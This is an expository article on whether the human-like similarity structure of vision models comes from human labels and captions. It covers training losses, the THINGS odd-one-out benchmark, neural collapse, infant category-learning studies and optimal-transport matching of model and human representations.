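# Do Human-Like Categories in Vision Models Come from Human Labels and Captions?

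## How vision models are trained and how their likeness to people is measured

An image-recognition network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The closer two lists are, the more alike the network treats the pictures. In many networks, the lists for dogs lie near those for wolves and the lists for chairs near those for tables, roughly as people would group the same pictures. This happens even in some networks trained without category names. Researchers call the degree of match human alignment, which here refers to similarities among objects, not to goals or values. They disagree about where the match comes from. The answer matters for networks that learn from data nobody has described or framed, because a match that depends on people's descriptions may not appear there.

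### Why pictures alone do not settle the categories

There are indefinitely many ways to sort a set of photographs, such as by dominant colour or by whether the number of brown pixels is even, and nothing in the photographs makes one of these the right way. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point with the invented word "grue", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out the argument. A thing is grue if someone examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. If every emerald examined before that date has been green, then every one has also been grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two make different predictions about the next emerald examined after the date. The date in the definition is not a reason to reject "grue", because a speaker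 who had grown up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green". Goodman's answer was that people prefer "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions, so the preference comes from the history of a language and not from the emeralds.

Satosi Watanabe applied the same worry to similarity. His 1969 "ugly duckling" theorem shows that if every possible predicate counts equally, a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), he proved a general theorem that covers both the grue emerald and the ugly duckling.

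Three pictures, of a dog, a wolf and a chair, can illustrate the theorem. Each possible group of them stands for one predicate ("belongs to this group"), and seven groups have at least one member. The dog and the wolf share two of these, the group of just those two and the group of all three. Every other pair also shares two. With n pictures, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² groups, because a group containing the pair may include or leave out each of the other n − 2 pictures. Some pairs can come out as more similar than others only if the groups have different weights, and the counting does not determine those weights. If "dog and wolf" has a weight of 5 and every other group a weight of 1, the dog and the wolf score 6 and the dog and the chair score 2.

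Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* considers ways to avoid this tie without weights, but settles on weighting properties by how natural or important they are. The tie doesn't depend on having infinitely many possible predicates, since the count above is finite and still produces it. One proposal is to count only genuine properties and exclude gerrymandered ones such as "is a dog or a chair". Blumson argues that several well-motivated restrictions of this kind still make every pair equally similar. On his reading, the philosopher David Armstrong's version leaves each thing with at most one property, which makes every resemblance zero.

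A network does not start with all pictures equally similar, as in Watanabe's argument, because pixel values and the network's wiring already make some pictures closer than others. But two photographs of dogs can differ in most of their pixels, so a network that groups them as people do must have come to weight visual features much as people do. This weighting could come from the labels and captions that people attach to pictures. It could also come from the world itself, if visible things fall into natural clusters and any good learner finds roughly the same ones. A third possible source is the choice of images, since people decide which pictures to take, keep and collect, and every large collection reflects those decisions. Each explanation may be partly true, and different explanations may apply to different categories.

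### Training with labels

All the networks discussed here learn by repeating the same cycle. The network processes some pictures, a formula called the loss scores how wrong its output is, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal settings to lower that score. The networks use different losses, so human judgment enters their training at different points.

A label-supervised model learns to give each picture the category name that people assigned to it. It computes a score for each of C categories, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks and Human*, give the loss, known as cross-entropy, which in a lighter notation is

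$$L = -\sum_{i}\sum_{c} q_i(c)\,\log p_i(c)$$

The sums run over all pictures i and all categories c. $p_i(c)$ is the probability that the network gives to category c for picture i, and $q_i(c)$ is 1 for the category people chose and 0 for all the others. Only the term for the chosen category is therefore nonzero, so the loss for each picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to that category. This loss is 0.36 for a probability of 0.7 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1.

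People chose the list of names and decided which name each picture got. The most common version of ImageNet, the standard collection, has 1,000 names and 1,281,167 pictures (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*). But the loss doesn't include how the names are related. If the right answer is "dog" and the network puts its remaining 0.3 of probability on "wolf", the loss is the same as if it had put the 0.3 on "chair". So when a label-supervised model ends up with dogs near wolves, the labels did not directly specify that.

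### Training with images alone

A self-supervised model gets no labels or captions. Its task comes from the pictures themselves, and there are several ways to build one.

In contrastive learning the task is to recognise two altered copies of one picture as belonging together. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced the best-known version, SimCLR. They take a batch of N pictures and make two random variants of each by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. Changes of this sort go by the name of augmentations. The network computes a representation for each of the 2N variants, and a small extra network compresses each representation into a shorter list z. For two variants i and j of the same picture the loss is

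$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

The function sim is cosine similarity, which multiplies two lists entry by entry, sums the results and divides by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. It equals 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The top of the fraction measures how close i is to its partner, and the bottom adds up its closeness to every other variant in the batch. The loss therefore falls as i moves closer to its partner and further from the variants of other pictures. In a batch of 8,192 pictures, each pair is compared with 16,382 of those variants. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the small extra network and keep the representation.

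This loss in effect treats every picture as its own category, and *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives a closely related loss from a label-supervised one. Pictures of two different dogs in the same batch therefore count as different categories, and the loss pushes them apart. If dogs still end up close together, something else must be the cause, perhaps the features that different dogs share.

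People still choose the augmentations, and choosing to distort colour means deciding in advance that colour should matter less. Chen and colleagues found that no single augmentation was enough. With cropping alone, the network could match two crops of the same photograph by colour alone, because such crops tend to have similar colours. Raising the strength of colour distortion from one eighth to full increased the network's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered that of a label-supervised network from 77.0% to 75.7%.

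To measure that accuracy, the researchers froze the network, trained a simple classifier on its representations, and counted how often the classifier gave the right ImageNet label. They used this score to study which designs worked. So although SimCLR's training loss uses no labels, labels helped people decide what the loss and the augmentations should be.

Self-distillation does away with strangers. In DINO, the method of Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one picture. Two of the crops are large and typically cover more than half of the picture, and several are small. The student receives them all, the teacher only the large ones. Each copy converts its output into probabilities over K slots, and the student learns to match the teacher:

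$$L = -\sum_{x}\sum_{x'\neq x}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t(x)^{(k)}\,\log P_s(x')^{(k)}$$

Here x runs over the two large crops, x′ runs over all crops other than x, and $P_t$ and $P_s$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. This is the label formula with the teacher's output in place of the label, so *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes that output as soft labels, though no one names the K slots. The loss does not directly change the teacher's settings, which are a slow running average of the student's. In Caron and colleagues' runs, this averaging kept the teacher somewhat better than the student throughout training.

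The model could meet its training objective without learning anything useful by giving the same output for every picture. Two adjustments to the teacher prevent this collapse. Centring subtracts a running mean from the teacher's outputs so that no slot can dominate, but on its own it would push the outputs towards a flat spread over all slots. Sharpening, which uses a low temperature in the teacher's softmax, has the opposite tendency. Caron and colleagues found that the two together were enough to prevent collapse.

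People chose DINO's crop sizes, colour changes and blur, and Caron and colleagues trained it on ImageNet's pictures with the labels removed. Matching small crops to large ones also assumes that a piece of a picture belongs with the whole, which suits a photograph with one main subject better than one of a cluttered street.

Masked reconstruction works differently again. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) divides a picture into square patches, removes a random 75% of them, and runs the main network on what is left. A lighter second network then fills in the missing patches. The loss, in the notation of Takahashi and colleagues, is the average squared error over the M missing patches,

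$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ holds the true pixel values of patch i and $\hat{x}_i$ the network's guess. The loss has no matching of altered copies, and so makes no demand that colour or position should cease to matter. Of the self-supervised losses here it has the least human judgment in it. People did choose the patch as the unit, pixels as the target and 75% as the share to hide, and that share did well on tests that use labels.

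### Training with captions

An image-text model learns to match pictures with the text found beside them. CLIP is the standard example; *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced it with 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. One network, $f_I$, computes a list of numbers for the picture, and another, $f_T$, computes a list of the same length for the text. For a batch of N pairs, the part of the loss that finds the right text for each picture is

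$$L_{\text{image to text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f_I(x_i),f_T(t_i))/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f_I(x_i),f_T(t_j))/\tau)}$$

CLIP's training loss averages two terms, one for finding the right text for each picture and one for finding the right picture for each text. The formula is SimCLR's, with a caption in place of the second variant of the picture. Takahashi and colleagues write a version that pools both sets of wrong pairings in one denominator, but the idea is the same.

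The human contribution is whatever somebody thought worth writing next to a picture. A caption is looser than a label, because the writer had no fixed list to choose from, and richer, because it may give the breed, the place or what the thing is for. Captions for related categories can also overlap. "A husky in the snow" and "a wolf in the snow" share most of their words, so the text network can put them close together. This gives the picture network a way to learn relations among categories that the label loss does not provide.

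### The odd-one-out task

To compare any of these networks with people, researchers need a record of what people find similar. The largest comes from THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) describes how the judgments were collected. A participant sees three pictures of different objects and picks the one least like the other two. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but much less clear for a knife, a table and a candelabra. Participants don't have to rate similarity with a number, which different people would do on different scales. The third picture also gives a context for comparing the other two, and researchers vary it widely to average over many contexts.

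The first release contained 1.46 million responses from 5,301 online workers. According to a commentary, *How the mind sees the world*, this sampled 0.14% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) later raised the total to 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people.

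Nobody can predict these answers perfectly, because people disagree. The makers of THINGS estimated the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, from 25 responses to each of 1,000 random triplets. It was 67.22%, give or take about one point. Chance is one in three, so a model that agrees with people half the time is about halfway between chance and the ceiling. Hebart and colleagues obtained similar ceilings of 68.7% and 67.7% from two new sets of responses. When they showed the same person a triplet more than once, the ceiling was 86%, though only 16 to 20 other triplets came between, and some people may have remembered their answer. Much of the gap between 67% and 100% therefore seems to reflect real differences between people, so a model at the ceiling would match a sort of average person.

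THINGS is also biased toward objects that people can name, because its objects were chosen from concrete nouns in American English. The odd-one-out task represents each noun with a single picture. People doing the task may be comparing the pictures or the concepts that the nouns name, and the data don't show which.

To get a network's answer, researchers find the two pictures whose representations have the highest cosine similarity and take the third as the odd one out. In an invented example, a network's representations have only two entries, one for fur-like texture and one for indoor background. A dog photographed on a carpet gets (1, 2), a wolf in the snow (2, 0), and a chair in a kitchen (0, 2). For the dog and the wolf, the dot product is 1×2 + 2×0 = 2 and the lengths are √5 and 2, so the cosine is 2/(2√5), or 0.45. For the dog and the chair it is 4/(2√5), or 0.89, and for the wolf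 and the chair it is 0. The network's odd one out is therefore the wolf, whereas nearly everyone would choose the chair.

Real networks have many layers, and researchers have to choose which one to take the numbers from. For label-supervised ImageNet models, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) test the last two layers and report the better result. For self-supervised models, they use only the layer that feeds the small extra network, which gives those models one chance at a good result instead of two.

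### Linear re-weighting

The invented network did register the fur. It gave the background too much weight. Linear re-weighting tests for this situation by fitting a matrix W to human answers, which stretches, shrinks or mixes the existing features while the network itself stays as it was. The similarity of pictures i and j becomes the product of $Wx_i$ and $Wx_j$, and the method assigns a probability to each possible pairing:

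$$p(\{a,b\}) = \frac{\exp(S_{a,b})}{\exp(S_{i,j})+\exp(S_{i,k})+\exp(S_{j,k})}$$

The algorithm then adjusts W until the pairs that people chose receive high probability. In the example, the original products are 2 for dog and wolf, 4 for dog and chair and 0 for wolf and chair, and the human answer gets a probability of 0.12. Multiply the fur feature by 1.5 and halve the background feature, and the products become 4.5, 1 and 0. The probability of the human answer is now 0.96. The cosines change as well:

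| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after | People's similarity (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, wolf | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| Dog, chair | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Wolf, chair | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

SimCLR's usual representation has 2,048 entries, so the matrix W has about 4.2 million adjustable entries, nearly as many as there are human responses in all of THINGS-data. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore fit W on one set of objects, test it on a separate set, and add a penalty that keeps the entries of W small. The 2025 work by Muttenthaler and colleagues adds a constant to each feature and uses a different penalty, which keeps W close to a plain rescaling so that near neighbours among the pictures remain near neighbours.

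A high score after re-weighting shows that the network had already computed the features people rely on, because a linear map cannot add a distinction that the representation lacks. By Watanabe's argument, the weights are what needs explaining, but here they came from the human answers, so the score does not show that the network weighted those features as people do on its own.

### Correlating similarity matrices

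Another measure uses all pairs at once. Researchers make two tables of the similarity between every pair of objects, one for people and one for the network, and correlate them. With 1,854 objects, there are about 1.7 million pairs. In the small table above, the correlation between the network's cosines and the human column is 0.11 before re-weighting and 0.83 after.

For a small set of objects, researchers can build the human table by counting. *From photos to sketches* takes all the trials that showed x and y together and computes the share in which people picked the third object as the odd one out. With 1,854 objects, there are too few responses per pair for that, so Hebart and colleagues fit a short list of non-negative numbers to each object so that the lists predicted people's choices. This gave 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" or "colourful". Instead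 of using triplets, other studies have people drag pictures around a screen until the distances reflect how similar the pictures seem. Muttenthaler and colleagues used two such datasets in 2022, one with 118 pictures and one with 144, each collected from 20 people.

A correlation over all pairs combines several kinds of agreement into one number. Takahashi and colleagues point out that a network that separates animals from vehicles but gets the relations among animals wrong can score about as well as one that gets both right. Such a network agrees with people at the coarse level (relations among broad kinds) but not at the fine level (relations among members of one kind). The difference between these levels is one reason the ranking of models can change with the measure.

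### Predicting brain responses

The remaining method uses recordings of brain activity instead of judgments. Hebart and colleagues scanned three people with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, while they looked at 8,740 pictures of 720 objects. Four others saw 22,448 pictures of all 1,854 objects during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields with much finer timing than functional MRI. Both groups kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and responded when an occasional artificial image appeared, without having to sort anything.

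To test a network against such data, researchers use most of the pictures to fit a linear map from the network's representation to each voxel's response, then predict the responses to the remaining pictures. They can also build a similarity matrix from the brain's response patterns and correlate it with the network's. They estimate the noise ceiling from repeated pictures, 100 of which were shown in every MRI session and 200 in every MEG session, because no model can predict how responses vary between showings of the same picture. In the MRI data, the ceiling was highest in early visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, where a model could explain at most about 80% of the variance. A good average score across the brain may therefore have little to do with object categories. The fitted map also re-weights the network's representation, with a separate set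 of weights for each voxel.

Brain recordings and similarity judgments also measure different things. Peterson and colleagues (2018), drawing on earlier work by Mur and colleagues, note that people's similarity judgments contain detail missing from the responses of the human inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Those responses are more like responses in the same region of monkeys' brains than like people's judgments.

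## The view that human-like categories come from labels and captions

On one view, the weights that Watanabe's argument leaves open come from words. A shared name for two very different-looking animals marks their differences as unimportant, while separate names for two similar-looking things mark some small difference as important. A network that learns from labels or captions receives millions of these hints, so people who hold this view expect it to match human judgment more closely than a network that learns from images alone.

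Man-made objects give the view its most intuitive support. *The nature of label-induced categories* points out that knives, wrenches, toothbrushes and pens have similar shapes and lengths, but people put them in different categories because they have different functions. Someone who only looked at them would have little reason to draw the boundaries there, but would at least know there were boundaries to look for after hearing the four names.

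### Words in human category learning

In 1995 the psychologists Sandra Waxman and Dana Markow described words as "invitations to form categories". *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* reviews experiments on this idea. Infants aged six to 15 months saw members of one category, such as dinosaurs. Some heard a naming phrase ("Look, it's a toma!"), while others heard "Look at this!" or a sequence of tones. Afterwards, only those who had heard the name looked longer at something outside the category, such as a fish, than at a new dinosaur. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, so those who had heard the name had apparently grouped the dinosaurs together.

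The number of names also matters. LaTourrette, Chan and Waxman (2023), in *A principled link between object naming and representation is available to infants*, tested infants aged 7 and 12 months. Hearing one name for several objects of the same kind led infants to remember more of what the objects had in common and less of their individual details, and hearing a different name for each object had the opposite effect. Label-supervised and contrastive training differ in much the same way. A label-supervised model gets one name for all the pictures in a category, whereas SimCLR, a contrastive method, in effect gives each picture its own name.

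*Categorization in infancy* reports, however, that infants formed a new category with or without labels. They attended to the features the objects shared when there was a label, and to the features that varied when there was none. Bothe, Trouillet and colleagues (2024), in *Words and arbitrary actions in early object categorization*, showed 90 infants videos of objects from a single category, accompanied by a word, an arbitrary action or both, and found only weak evidence that words had an advantage. *Labels Direct Infants' Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning* considers the possibility that a name helps just by making an object more noticeable, in which case other sounds should help too.

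In a well-known 2007 study, Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland had adults learn to tell apart two types of "alien", one to approach and one to escape from. The participants knew that there were exactly two types, so names were redundant, but people who received names learned faster. This result may not be reliable. *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?* (Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams, 2026) repeated one of the experiments online and found that people who received names did not learn faster.

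Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Mind Melds*, tested whether names make people's similarity judgments more alike. They generated new shapes from two visibly different prototypes and had two groups practise picking out a shape they had just seen. One group heard "a talp" or "a gek" with each shape, depending on its prototype, and the other heard white noise. Both groups, and a third that had not practised, then arranged 20 shapes on a screen, placing similar ones close together. The researchers correlated the distances in each person's arrangement with those of everyone else in the same group. The average correlation was 0.20 with names, 0.12 with white noise and 0.11 without practice. In a second experiment, which used distorted circles and squares, the corresponding averages were 0.35, 0.27 and 0.21.

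In the first experiment, the whole difference was associated with how cleanly people separated the two types. Lupyan explains this with the label-feedback hypothesis, which holds that hearing one name with many examples links the name most strongly to the features they share. Later, seeing an example brings the name to mind, which strengthens those features. *Semantic influences on object detection* criticizes some of the experiments behind this hypothesis for pairing the same word with the same picture many times, because participants may have learned to respond to some simple feature of that picture.

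Even the people who heard no names placed shapes of one type closer together than shapes of different types. The names strengthened a division that people could already see. The example of the knives and pens requires a stronger effect, in which the names supply the division.

### What a single category name can teach a network

We can work out exactly what a network can learn from the usual kind of label. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven standard picture collections, including ImageNet. They kept training after the networks got almost every training picture right. The representations of all the training pictures in a category shrank towards a single point, the category's centre. The centres moved until they were all equally far from their common average and every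 pair formed the same angle. Papyan and his colleagues called this neural collapse.

With K categories, the cosine between any two centres approaches −1/(K−1). To see why, measure each centre from the common average and scale it to length 1, which gives K vectors u₁ to u_K. They sum to zero, because the centres were equally far from their average. If every pair has the same cosine c, then

$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{K}u_i\Big\rVert^2 = K + K(K-1)\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

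The first K comes from multiplying each vector by itself, and K(K−1) is the number of ordered pairs of different vectors. If the categories are dog, wolf and fire engine, the cosine is −0.5 and the three centres are 120 degrees apart. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the cosine is about −0.001, so every pair is almost at a right angle.

This derivation takes it for granted that all pairs end up with the same cosine. Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, proved that they do in a simplified problem, where each category is a single point that can move freely on a sphere with at least K−1 dimensions. In the three-category case, and with the scale of the similarities set to 1, the dog's share of the loss is

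$$\ell_{\text{dog}}=\log\left(1+e^{\cos(\text{dog, wolf})-1}+e^{\cos(\text{dog, fire engine})-1}\right)$$

When the two cosines add up to −1, the loss is 0.37 if both are −0.5. If the dog moves towards the wolf, so that the cosines become 0 and −1, the loss rises to 0.41. An exponential grows faster at higher values, so the closer pair adds more to the loss than the more distant pair takes away. The squared length in the first formula cannot be negative, so the average cosine cannot fall below −1/(K−1). The loss is therefore lowest when every pair's cosine equals that limit.

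If neural collapse were complete, a label-supervised network would treat a dog as no nearer to a wolf than to a fire engine. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the collapse on training pictures but found that it fails on test pictures, which the network hasn't seen. Some categories can therefore remain closer together than others, and *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition* reports that networks trained on ordinary object names come to reflect how related the objects are in meaning. The labels did not contain those relations, so the networks most likely learned them from visible features that related things share, which is a difficulty for the view that words are the source. The absence of those relations from the labels may also help explain why some label-supervised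 models score near chance on the odd-one-out task.

### Broader names

A defender of the labels view can reply that ImageNet's labels are a poor imitation of how people name things. Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* that ImageNet labels dogs only by breed, whereas a child commonly hears the same animal called both "dog" and "Dalmatian". When they trained networks on labels at several levels of specificity, the networks reproduced classic patterns in how people generalise from examples.

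A second, broader label adds the missing information about which categories are alike. Let five numbers stand for the labels dog, wolf, fire engine, animal and vehicle. A picture of a dog gets (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), a wolf (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) and a fire engine (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). The cosine between the dog's labels and the wolf's is now 0.5, and between the dog's and the fire engine's it is 0. Seoyoung Ahn, Gregory Zelinsky and Gary Lupyan tested labels of this sort in 2021. According to the summary in *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games*, networks trained on superordinate names (broad ones such as "animal"), with or without everyday names such as "dog", had more robust and more human-like representations than networks trained on the usual narrow names.

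In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) went much further and reduced ImageNet's 1,000 names to eight classes. In one version, the classes came from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold in a hand or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model sorted the ImageNet categories by these distinctions, and the researchers corrected its answers by hand. A network trained from scratch on the eight classes matched the THINGS similarity judgments more closely than the same network trained on all 1,000 names, even though a choice among eight classes carries only 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 for 1,000.

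A different set of eight classes did better still. Mehta and Bonner found the three directions along which CLIP's representations of the ImageNet pictures vary most, and split the pictures in half along each. A network trained on the resulting classes matched human judgments more closely than every other pretrained model in their comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, a recent self-supervised model. With coarse classes of this kind, a network trained on 10,000 pictures matched the judgments more closely than the 1,000-name network trained on about a million.

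So broad categories seem to matter a great deal for matching people, as Ahn and her colleagues would predict, but they apparently need not come from words. Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends when they took the classes from DINOv3, which learned without labels or captions. Classes taken from raw pixels did poorly, so the division has to reflect something a network has already learned.

Their measure, a correlation over all pairs of objects, also favours coarse agreement. When they checked individual objects, the eight-class network was better for 82% of them. But each check compared an object with all the others, so a network could still do well while confusing dog breeds.

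### How captions carry similarity

Captions can carry relations at both levels without anyone deciding on a hierarchy. For example, the pictures of dogs might have two captions, "a dog howling in the woods" and "a dog asleep in the street", while the wolf's caption is "a wolf howling in the woods" and the fire engine's is "a fire engine parked in the street". The counts of the main words for each animal or object form a vector, with "fire engine" treated as one word. The dog's vector has a 2 for "dog" and a 1 each for "howling", "woods", "asleep" and "street", so its length is √8. The wolf and the fire engine have three words each, so their vectors have length √3. The dog and the wolf share "howling" and "woods", which gives a cosine of 2/√24, or about 0.41. The table compares this with the two kinds of label.

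| Pair | One label each | A narrow and a broad label | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, wolf | 0 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Dog, fire engine | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Wolf, fire engine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dogs and wolves are related in the captions because people use the same words about both, even though nobody wrote that both are animals. The score of 0.20 for the dog and the fire engine comes from the mention of the street in both captions. Captions therefore also reflect which things appear in the same places, which is different from being the same kind of thing. A real text network does more than count words, and can learn to treat different words, such as "howling" and "barking", as similar.

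The similarity still has to get from the captions to the pictures. It does so most directly in a method that Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, used. They started with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that could already classify ImageNet pictures. A captioning model called BLIP-2 wrote a caption for every picture, and a text network turned each caption into a list of 768 numbers. The ResNet then had to produce this list from the picture while still naming the category:

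$$L = L_{\text{category}} + 100\,L_{\text{caption}}$$

The second term is the average squared difference between the network's list and the caption's. If it were zero, the network's lists for any two pictures would have the same cosine as the lists for their captions.

Captions shape CLIP's categories less directly. The text network learns at the same time as the picture network, and when a dog and a wolf appear in the same batch, the loss treats the wolf's caption as a wrong answer for the dog. But training also moves both pictures towards captions about howling and woods, which the text network encodes from the same words. The two pictures are therefore likely, but not certain, to end up close together.

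Lu and Wang tested how training on captions changed individual units in the network. Using a procedure from brain imaging, they showed the network faces, bodies, places, written words and scrambled images. They counted a unit as category-selective if it responded significantly more to one category than to each of the others. In a late layer, the share of face-selective units rose from 2.0% to 7.0% after training on captions, while the share rose from 1.3% to 5.3% for bodies, from 0.8% to 3.1% for places and from 1.2% to 6.3% for written words. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 76.1%.

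The selective units were also less selective in the caption-trained network, especially in later layers. Lu and Wang measured selectivity as the difference between a unit's average response to its preferred category and its average response to the others, divided by the sum of the two. A unit that responds with 3 to faces and 1 to everything else scores 50%. CLIP differed from the original ResNet in the same ways. Lu and Wang interpret this as language linking related categories, so that more units respond to each category but less exclusively.

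Both networks learned from the same ImageNet pictures, so extra images cannot explain the change. Extra training might explain it, because Lu and Wang describe no matching extra round for the original network. They also did not compare either network with brain recordings, so the result shows that captions reorganise a network, but not that they make it more human-like.

### Matching objects without knowing which is which

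The most detailed evidence for the view comes from Takahashi and colleagues, who wanted a test that could tell coarse agreement from fine agreement. When researchers correlate two similarity matrices, they line up the dog in the human data with the dog in the model's data before they start. Takahashi and colleagues withheld this information. They used a method called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, which receives only the distances among the 1,854 THINGS objects, once for people and once for the model, and looks for the pairing that makes the two sets of distances agree best:

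$$\mathrm{GWD}=\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

D_ij is the distance between objects i and j for people, and D′_kl is the distance between objects k and l in the model. Γ_ik is how much of object i on the human side the method assigns to object k on the model side. Every object has the same total amount to assign, so the method can't match everything to one object.

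For example, the distances between three objects might be the same for people and for the model: 1 between dog and wolf, 4 between dog and chair, and 5 between wolf and chair. The correct pairing has a mismatch of 0. Swapping the dog and the wolf raises the mismatch to only 0.44, because they have similar distances to the chair, while swapping the dog and the chair raises it to 7.1. A model with rather inaccurate distances can therefore still separate dogs from chairs, but it needs quite accurate distances to separate dogs from wolves.

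There are far too many ways to pair 1,854 objects to try them all, and a search can get stuck on a poor pairing. Takahashi and colleagues therefore ran 500 searches for each model from random starting points and kept the pairing that fit best. An object counted as correctly matched if its largest share went to the same object in the model. Guessing would get about one object in 1,854 right. The researchers also counted how often an object went to something in the right broad category, such as any animal for a dog.

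| Training | Correlation with people | Correct objects | Correct broad category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (CLIP) | about 0.5 | 26.2% for the best, about 20% for two others | about 50% for the best |
| Labels | about 0.4 | about 10% for some | above 40% for some |
| Images alone, then labels | about 0.45 | about 10% for some | above 40% for some |
| Images alone | about 0.4 | chance | chance, about 15% |

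The correlations in the table don't include the masked autoencoder, the model that fills in missing patches, which reached only about 0.1, or about 0.25 after further training with labels. Among the other models, correlations differ little between kinds of training, but results on the matching test differ sharply. The best CLIP model matched about 486 of the 1,854 objects correctly and matched many of the others to related objects. One of the SimCLR models, with a correlation of about 0.4, matched none correctly.

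But these figures come from the most successful models. Most of the other models trained on labels or captions stayed near chance when Takahashi and colleagues kept the lowest-cost pairing. They therefore also reported each model's result from the search, out of 500, with the most correct matches. By this count, most models trained with words reached around 10%, and the best self-supervised model reached 1.46%, or 27 objects. This makes the test easier for every model, because picking the best search requires knowing the right answers.

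Self-supervised models did better at the coarse level. In their best searches, the contrastive ones put about 25% of objects in the right broad category. When Takahashi and colleagues sorted each model's representations into clusters and compared the clusters with categories people had assigned, contrastive models did about as well as label-supervised ones. The masked autoencoder did poorly on both tests. At least some self-supervised models therefore form broad human-like groups without words. The case that words matter is strongest for relations between objects within those groups.

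OpenAI's version of CLIP learned from 400 million pictures, while most of the label-supervised and self-supervised models learned from only the 1.3 million in the standard ImageNet set. But one of the CLIP models that matched about 20% of objects had learned from just 12 million captioned pictures, while SEER, the self-supervised model that reached 1.46%, had learned from about a billion, so the number of pictures alone cannot explain the gap between them. The two models also differed in architecture and in which pictures they learned from, which makes this comparison weaker evidence than those that hold the training images fixed.

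In a better-controlled comparison, labels did contribute something at the fine level. Takahashi and colleagues tested SimCLR networks that learned from ImageNet pictures alone, and networks of the same design that then received the labels for those pictures. Two of the three label-trained versions rose from chance to about 10% correct. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues likewise found in an earlier workshop abstract, *Self-supervised learning facilitates neural representation structures that can be unsupervisedly aligned*, that self-supervised training followed by labels gave a closer match than either kind of training alone.

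This is puzzling if giving each picture one name doesn't specify how the categories are related. One possible explanation is that training on the labels led the network to give less weight to features that vary among pictures with the same name, such as background and lighting. The remaining features, such as fur or wheels, would then get more weight, and the relations among categories could come from those features. On this account, the labels help determine how much weight each feature gets, consistent with the view, but the relations come from the images.

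The comparison also left out the strongest self-supervised candidates, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which are larger successors to DINO. Takahashi and colleagues tested SimCLRv2, SEER and the masked autoencoder. Their finding that no self-supervised model matched people at the fine level therefore covers only the five self-supervised models they tested.

Takahashi and colleagues argue that the odd-one-out task encourages people to compare what objects mean and not just how they look, which gives an advantage to models trained on words. If someone groups a stethoscope with a syringe because both belong in a hospital, a model trained only on pictures of single objects may have no way to learn this connection. A low score would then show that the model lacks some human knowledge about objects, but it could still represent their appearance much as people do.

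### Words and the visual cortex

Brain recordings should be less affected by this problem, since people in a scanner usually only look at the pictures. Takahashi and colleagues cite Aria Wang and colleagues (2023), who found that CLIP predicts functional MRI responses better than other models do. The title of that paper credits both "natural language supervision" and "a large and diverse dataset". CLIP differs from an ImageNet model in both, so comparing the two models can't separate their effects. Better prediction also doesn't establish that language shaped the cortex. Studies of stroke patients address that question more directly.

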